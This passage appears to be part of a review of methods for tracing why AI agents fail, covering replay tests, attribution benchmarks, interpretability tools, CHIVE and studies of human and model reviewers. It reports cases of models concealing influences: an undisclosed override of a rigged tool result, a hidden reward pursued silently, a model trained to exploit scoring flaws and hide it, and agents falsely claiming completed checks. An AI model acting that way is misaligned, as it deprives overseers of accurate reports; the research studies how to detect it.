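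To look for the decisive step in an agent's run, Shah's method keeps everything before a step fixed, has the same model decide again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times. Because the model also makes new decisions at every later step, an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. The method has passed tests only on artificial examples with known causes.

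A replay also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies of each and ran the same fixed sequence of actions from them, without a language model. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Restoring it too made every copy match the original run.

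Agreement between copies is therefore not enough. Before removing the shift note, the plant should rerun the unedited prompt and check that 12.0 t/h comes up again reasonably often. If it almost never does, the record is missing something or the model is different, and the plant may learn little about the original recommendation from testing the altered prompt.

Live tools make an exact replay harder. The analyser will show a different value by the time of the test, and nobody should cut the steam again just for a test. If the log holds the original results, the software can return those instead of calling the tools. This works until the assistant requests something new in the altered run, such as a laboratory sample it didn't request when it had the note. The tester would then have to invent a result or stop the run, though a consistent change in the assistant's requests would already be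 evidence that the note mattered. Shah used simulated tools and excluded real ones with side effects.

### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Reruns take work, and an alternative is to give the log to another model and ask what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs to identify these errors. They were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations and sometimes disagreed before discussing them.

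The best method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for naming the step, a different one, was right in 14.2%. On the shorter logs from automatically generated systems, GPT-4o named the step correctly in 12.5–13.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, which is worse than random guessing (19%). For logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

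Those models are now old, but *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that newer benchmarks also found strong models poor at identifying the exact step, and that the reference answers in all these benchmarks are judgements. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides 220 failed runs with full traces and rerunnable systems, so researchers can at least test a proposed explanation.

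High scores on these benchmarks can also mislead. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that, in the data they examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67–96% of the time without reading anything. In their own collection of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up, so no single action had made success impossible.

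Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a different shortcut in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers plant an error in each run. On 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56–59% of cases. A simple classifier found it in every run from the wording of individual steps, without comparing any claim with earlier evidence. Models trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

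Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replaced the annotators with reruns. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action at one step. Software restores the shop to its state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does this with the agent's original action as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help:

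causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 current models, at 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it ranked eighth by causal repair. Agreement with other models was therefore a poor guide to whether a model's proposed correction would work.

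A successful repair does not necessarily identify the original cause. Checking the product with a laboratory sample before the cut could prevent a bad batch at the column, whether the trouble began with a stuck analyser or a change in the feed. The 12.0 t/h recommendation also meets its objective, so there is no failure to explain. When there are hundreds of inputs, a model that reads the log can still help identify which to test first. If it picks out the shift note, the plant can check this by running the assistant with and without the note.

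## Reading the model's internal state

A counterfactual test can show that the shift note changed the recommendation, but someone has to suspect the note first. The tester also has to be able to remove the suspected cause, and editing the prompt can't remove a goal that the model acquired in training. Interpretability researchers look for such causes in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt.

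*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A log would contain both numbers but no reason for the choice. The activations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that this result outweighed the tool's. An operator would want to know if an assistant had overridden the analyser's result in the same way.

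### What goes in and what comes out

In the table, "an activation" means the full list of numbers that one layer of the network produces at one token.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The few labelled features active at that token, such as "ends in 91" |
| Attribution graph | A prompt and one particular answer | Paths from features to the answer, with an estimate of each feature's effect |
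| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in plain language | An answer in plain language |
| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A description in a few short paragraphs |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later |

#### Features and the paths between them

Many researchers believe that a network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the texts where it is most active.

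An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. In the arithmetic case, a feature for "ends in 91" was active across the original problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends in 91" feature contributed more. The graph is closer to what the operator needs than a list of features because it connects a cause to a result. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of both methods are still complex.

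#### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained further to accept activations as well as text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training a model with eight billion parameters on about a million examples took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. An investigator at the column could give the oracle the activations from the recommendation and ask, "Is the model trying to please management?"

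The question put to an oracle may suggest its answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the investigator would learn only what the prompt already said. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

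#### Describing an activation

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model, one of which turns an activation into text while the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards them for a close match, so a description that leaves out something important should score badly. Researchers measure the match as the fraction of variance explained:

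fraction explained = 1 − error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error of always guessing the average activation

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training does not directly reward true statements, so the description for a text about a royal dynasty may name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. They found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the same kind of training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Under either finding, readers should check any single detail before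 accepting it.

#### Words the model is ready to write

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a more direct route from activations to words. They calculated how a small change in an activation at one layer would alter the model's final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

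J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the activation)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out words that the activation would generally make the model more likely to write, even if they never appear in this answer.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the list when the model's output did not mention a test. The basic method covers only concepts that fit in one token, so it could list "steam" but would need an extension for "impurity limit". Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

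### Goals missing from the written answer

These tools are most promising when a model follows a goal it does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a line of code in its instructions that showed a reward for even numbers. Without the line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number. The model never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did.

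The researchers then tested whether this information affected the model's answers. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often, which is better evidence that the information influenced its answers than the description alone. But the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

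In a harder test, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the hidden aim without seeing the training data. The autoencoder's output often linked the chocolate to known biases in the scoring system, although the conversation did not mention them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents.

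### CHIVE

Most odd behaviour doesn't come from a goal that researchers planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and runs counterfactual tests to explain it. For the evaluation, it worked as follows:

1. The model under study answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.
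2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It wrote a yes-or-no question that would detect the behaviour in a single answer.
3. The investigator edited the prompt, collected 30 new answers and repeated this for 10 to 15 edits. A separate model applied the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation.

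Cheaper runs, which supplied training data, used 5 to 8 edits and 10 answers per edit. An investigation cost about one to two dollars in investigator fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

#### Two causes CHIVE found

In one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, had to explain animation code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so with 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

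Other edits ruled out rival explanations. Removing the surrounding code left the error rate at 93%, so the animation was not the cause. Adding a comment explaining what each parameter did only reduced the rate to 73%. When the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", the model made the mistake 57% of the time. This suggests that the error comes from names that imply the ends of a range.

Qwen3-8B, using chain of thought, was asked to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the show was moved to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. The show was just as famous in both positions, so the stated reason left out the most important cause, which was the show's place in the list. Unlike in the hint tests,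 researchers had not planted a cue.

#### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They gave an AI agent the transcript of a model's behaviour and asked for the probability that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They already knew the answer from CHIVE's experiments, and counted an edit as effective if it had shifted the rate by at least 50 points and ineffective if the shift was at most 15.

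Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of the three tools up to five times. The score is the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen effective edit a higher probability than a randomly chosen ineffective one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts were:

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
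|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B or when the agent could make more calls. Another model adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not help either. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three of them on natural-language autoencoders, so they were not hostile to the tools.

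#### Cause and effect without the connection

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. In the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 effective edits, the researchers found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 3 cases (0.6%). Reading the description of every token, instead of only the tokens the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues were common but added almost nothing to what the agent could see in the transcript.

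In one case, a user asked an agent what goals video streamers set but did not name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name, in its tool call. That name was also the default value for a different tool in the prompt, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers. After reading them, the predicting agent, which had been leaning towards the right answer, lowered its probability that the default mattered from 56% to 32%.

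The same difficulty would arise at the invented column. A description of the assistant's internal state at "12.0 t/h" might mention both management's wish for less steam and the proposed cut. The assistant had read about both, so they could appear whether or not the note affected the recommendation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same general objection in its title.

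This also explains why the tools succeed with planted goals. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, that word can show up in the activations even when nothing in the prompt refers to it, so it stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually some part of the prompt, which is harder to pick out from the rest.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reached a similar result with another test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They marked a wrong answer as correct and used descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations to judge whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Giving the autoencoder information from more layers and earlier tokens improved its performance on several other tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different circumstances. The tools may also be failing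 to extract it.

#### What the test left out

Karvonen and colleagues excluded every tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because such a tool could run the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. Their finding therefore doesn't apply to the "reward" and "penalty" experiment. They also didn't test attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. Some of the edits may have been impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool could have scored.

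They accept that the task is artificial, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when a model may suspect that it is being tested. They regard the failure as a bad sign for those cases, because the tools missed causes that were easier to establish.

A common defence of such tools is that they suggest explanations, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with autoencoders, by giving two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. The models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier.

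### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model its own earlier answer, described an edit to the prompt and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The training target was a "yes" or "no" taken from the experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

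They then tested both models on planted hints that were not part of the training. In one set, a user gave an opinion on whether the writer of a post was to blame for a conflict. In the other, a cue pointed to one answer to an exam question. Each model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions about each model from the transcript.

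In separate training runs, the models learned to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. For these, the test was whether the explanation blamed the hint when the hint had mattered and left it out when it had not. Averaging the error rates over both sets of hints gives these accuracies:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction, before training | 50% | 55% |
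| Yes-or-no prediction, after training | 76% | 64% |
| Yes-or-no prediction by Opus 4.8 | 80% | 72% |
| Open-ended explanation, before training | 52% | 59% |
| Open-ended explanation, after training | 51% | 68% |
| Open-ended explanation by Opus 4.8 | 62% | 64% |

The hint had mattered in half the cases in each set, so guessing would score 50%. Prediction improved in both models, but explanation improved only in the larger one. On new investigations by CHIVE, including some based on a different source of prompts, both trained predictors came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on the 0.5-to-1 scale. On the same investigations, the open-ended explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong.

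Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that removing the hint would change its answer, while Qwen3.5-397B rarely did. Even after training, the 397B model recognised only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict. Suppose again that the shift note influences 200 of the column assistant's 1,000 recommendations. If the assistant answered like the trained 397B model, a "no" would lower the chance that the note had influenced the recommendation only from 20% to 18% (178 ÷ 978). At the trained 8B model's rates, a "no" would lower it to about 5% (36 ÷ 764).

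Such an answer is still a declared link, but its error rate gives the operator some idea of how much to trust it. The improvement does not appear to come from the model examining its own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a similar-sized Llama model on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that other model did. A plant could therefore train a separate model to predict the assistant's behaviour and leave the assistant unchanged. When an input is as easy to remove as the shift note, the plant would do better to test the assistant without it.

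### Following a suggestion through the model

Once a test has shown that an input matters, researchers can look for where in the network it has its effect. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, did this for a suggestion that models rarely acknowledged. They asked two open-weight models whether people who had described a personal conflict were in the wrong. They added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" to half the prompts.

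The suggestion reduced Gemma-4-E4B's agreement with the verdicts of an online community from 76.2% to 72.6%, and a DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%. Among 500 responses from each model, the researchers found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that explicitly acknowledged the suggestion. They searched for keywords and then read the matches, so they may have missed some.

A model's wording varies from run to run, which makes two answers hard to compare, so Im and colleagues kept each written response fixed. At every token, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small additional network to alter the activations at a middle layer so that the model, when the suggestion was absent, would give the same probabilities as when it was present, and vice versa. The tokens where these alterations had the most effect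 were candidates for the positions through which the suggestion influenced the model.

Many of the candidates were in the wording of the question, which came after the suggestion. Others were spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks in the response. To check them, the researchers removed the additional network and used activation patching, in which they copied the activations at those tokens from a run with the suggestion into one without it, or the other way round. They measured how far this closed the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

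recovery = 1 − gap after patching ÷ original gap

Patching both groups of tokens recovered 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, considerably more than patching the same number of random tokens. In one case, removing the suggestion's influence this way made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine", rather than "choose", whether the author was in the wrong.

Patching intervenes in the model, so it gives causal evidence, a kind the CHIVE comparison excluded. The evidence covers one suggestion and two fairly small models, and more than four-fifths of the gap remains unexplained. The method also starts with two prompts that differ in a known way, so an investigator at the column would already have to suspect the shift note. A counterfactual test would show with less work whether the note mattered. Im and colleagues' method could then show how the note influenced an answer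 that didn't mention it.

### Who can use these tools

All these tools need the model's activations, and training or patching also requires control over how the model runs. In practice, that means having the model's weights (its parameters), but an ordinary customer of a hosted model receives only text and perhaps some probabilities. A plant that rents Claude therefore cannot run a natural-language autoencoder on it, although Anthropic can.

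A plant that runs an open-weight model can recompute the activations from its saved prompts, and it may not have to train its own tools to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released natural-language autoencoders for several open models, and people can try them on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. The site also has readings from the Jacobian lens and labels for sparse autoencoders.

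Training a new natural-language autoencoder takes far more computation than training a small activation oracle. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The autoencoder is also slow to use, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. If a recommendation at the column involved 50,000 tokens of text, describing the activation at every token would produce about 25 million tokens. The investigator would have to choose a few places to look, and Im and colleagues' results suggest that a line break could be one of them.

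A plant that uses a hosted model could ask the provider to investigate an important case. The plant could also give the same prompt to an open-weight model and study that one, but the result would not show what happened inside the hosted model.

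## How reviewers use traces and explanations

An operator with half an hour to approve a steam cut usually decides after reading a trace or a summary of one. The operator will seldom run a counterfactual test first and will almost never see the model's activations. Experiments with people and with language models give some idea of how well such reviewers catch mistakes.

### Following advice too often or too rarely

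Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. At the invented column, a reviewer would make an error of commission by approving the cut while the analyser is stuck, and an error of omission by overlooking a leak because the assistant had not mentioned it.

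Limited attention is the usual explanation for why reviewers skip independent checks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip these checks when their minds are already busy. Language models may add to the problem, because their advice comes with a fluent explanation that makes it seem more credible.

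People can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on tasks where they could confirm the right answer by eye. The public accepted wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

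Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they have experience and a stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the studies that found bias in similar conditions found much less of it. An experienced operator on a familiar column may therefore be less likely to accept a wrong recommendation than the average participant in these experiments.

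Adding an explanation does not reliably help reviewers. In the trial by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati described earlier, one-sided explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Three studies of a computer-use agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested what people catch when they can read a full trace. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace includes the planned steps, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about AI agents.

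#### Errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

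The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

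Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only when something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

#### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had completed. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. The full trace was always available beside the shorter display.

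| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own set of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

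Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a step in a sensible plan can be done badly. In the aquarium example, looking up the prices, multiplying and subtracting is the right plan whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

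Participants still wanted to see the process. Some felt lost with the specification. Participants consulted the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the citation display. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four formats but ranked it best for checking an answer.

#### Faster checking and more confidence

The third study tested a new interface that combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the highlighted text and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

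| | Original display | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly, so even the gain in speed is uncertain.

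The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both were right answers that participants had rejected with the original display. Participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but those who missed errors were more confident with the new one. A confident operator probably won't call a colleague before approving an action, as an unsure one might.

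The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to this confidence. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, which made a declared link look like a completed check. At the column, "impurity within limit" would get a tick even if the analyser were stuck.

Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely, so many redid the task themselves. This may have evened out the results. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors.

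### When checking costs less than redoing the work

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe explanations so cumbersome that people check less, or spend longer checking than the task itself would have taken.

Suppose an operator at the invented column needs five minutes to work out the right steam flow from the procedure, but fifteen to read the assistant's trace. Since reading the trace takes longer, the operator will skip it and either do the calculation or approve the cut without checking it. If the screen instead shows "(2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 0.15 = 12.0" next to the limit from step 7, the operator can check the arithmetic in half a minute.

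This quick check would not detect the stuck analyser. To detect that, the operator needs a laboratory sample, which takes 40 minutes. Rewording the explanation cannot shorten this wait, but a second analyser could. Quick checks may also draw attention away from slower ones. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants often checked parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

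The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving the cut takes one click but changing it to 12.5 t/h requires a form and a written justification, the plant is making it harder for operators to act on their doubts.

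### Control rooms and a press line

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setting closer to real plant operation than office workers checking aquarium prices. They divided 48 volunteers, mostly students, into a group of 23 with on-screen procedures and a group of 25 who also had an AI adviser. The adviser used a model of the plant to identify the fault, warned of its possible consequences, and recommended actions with specific values.

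Each participant dealt with three faults. The table shows the average time before the participant took the first corrective action.

| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control fails in heat recovery | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. The third fault was also the most complicated, because someone had to go out into the plant to fix it while the participant kept the reactor from overheating.

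When the researchers asked questions during each scenario about the plant's current state and what might happen next, the group with the adviser scored significantly lower. The two groups' ratings of their own awareness afterwards did not differ, so self-ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but the evidence for this is weaker. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six components, only frustration was lower with the adviser. Average heart rate was also lower, at the edge of statistical significance.

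*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) uses eye-tracking data to analyse the same experiment. Participants with the adviser looked more at its suggestion than at the procedure. They reacted faster than those without it, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. During the third fault, when many alarms sounded together, participants with the adviser followed the correct settings less accurately and reported a higher workload. Participants who found the suggestions easier to understand tended to show more awareness, but this correlation does not show that better explanations would raise awareness.

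The researchers measured how quickly people acted on good advice. They treated the adviser's suggestions as the best available response, so the experiment could not show whether people would catch bad advice, which is when the loss of awareness would matter most. The participants were also students, and experienced operators may respond differently.

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) studied only three experienced operators as they handled four faults on a simulated control panel. Apak based the panel on a month of sensor data from a hydraulic press in a car factory. One interface showed only warnings and error codes. The other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended correction. Apak reports that operators had steadier trust and better awareness with the fuller interface, and spent more effort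 making sense of warnings with the bare one. Operators were also sceptical of correct warnings that did not fit their routine.

Apak gives no separate figures for the two interfaces and states that the differences are not statistically validated. The fuller interface also told operators what to do, so any benefit could have come from the advice rather than the explanation. The study is useful mainly for its observations, which a larger trial could test.

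### Language models as reviewers

If operators lack time to read traces, an organisation may have a second language model review each recommendation first. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the trace affects such a reviewer when the recommendation and evidence stay the same.

Five models reviewed an assistant's recommendations in 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The reviewing model sees four candidates, seven extracts from reviews, and the assistant's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. In the correct version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which meets every criterion. In the wrong version, it recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive, and one of the extracts complains about an $80 meal there.

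The researchers varied how much work the assistant claimed to have done. Its recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each criterion, or the same walkthrough plus a claim to have re-examined the criterion in question. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each extract named the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgements.

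#### Detecting errors and being ready to reject

A reviewer that rejects everything catches every error, so the share of errors caught has to be read together with the share of good work rejected. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two into separate measures of ability and caution:

d′ = z(share of wrong work rejected) − z(share of right work rejected)

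c = −½ × [z(share of wrong work rejected) + z(share of right work rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong work from right. A lower c means the reviewer is more inclined to reject work, whether right or wrong.

The models rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations at every level of detail, and 98% of those rejections named the criterion that the recommendation had violated. However, when the extracts lacked restaurant names, detailed traces raised the share of right recommendations that the models rejected from 39% to 60%. The longer traces made the models more inclined to reject recommendations (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59) without noticeably changing their ability to recognise errors (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66).

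The next table gives the share of right recommendations that each model rejected, comparing no trace with the most elaborate one.

| Model | No names on extracts: no trace → elaborate trace | Names on extracts: no trace → elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were much steadier. Their rates without names rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases too small to distinguish from chance.

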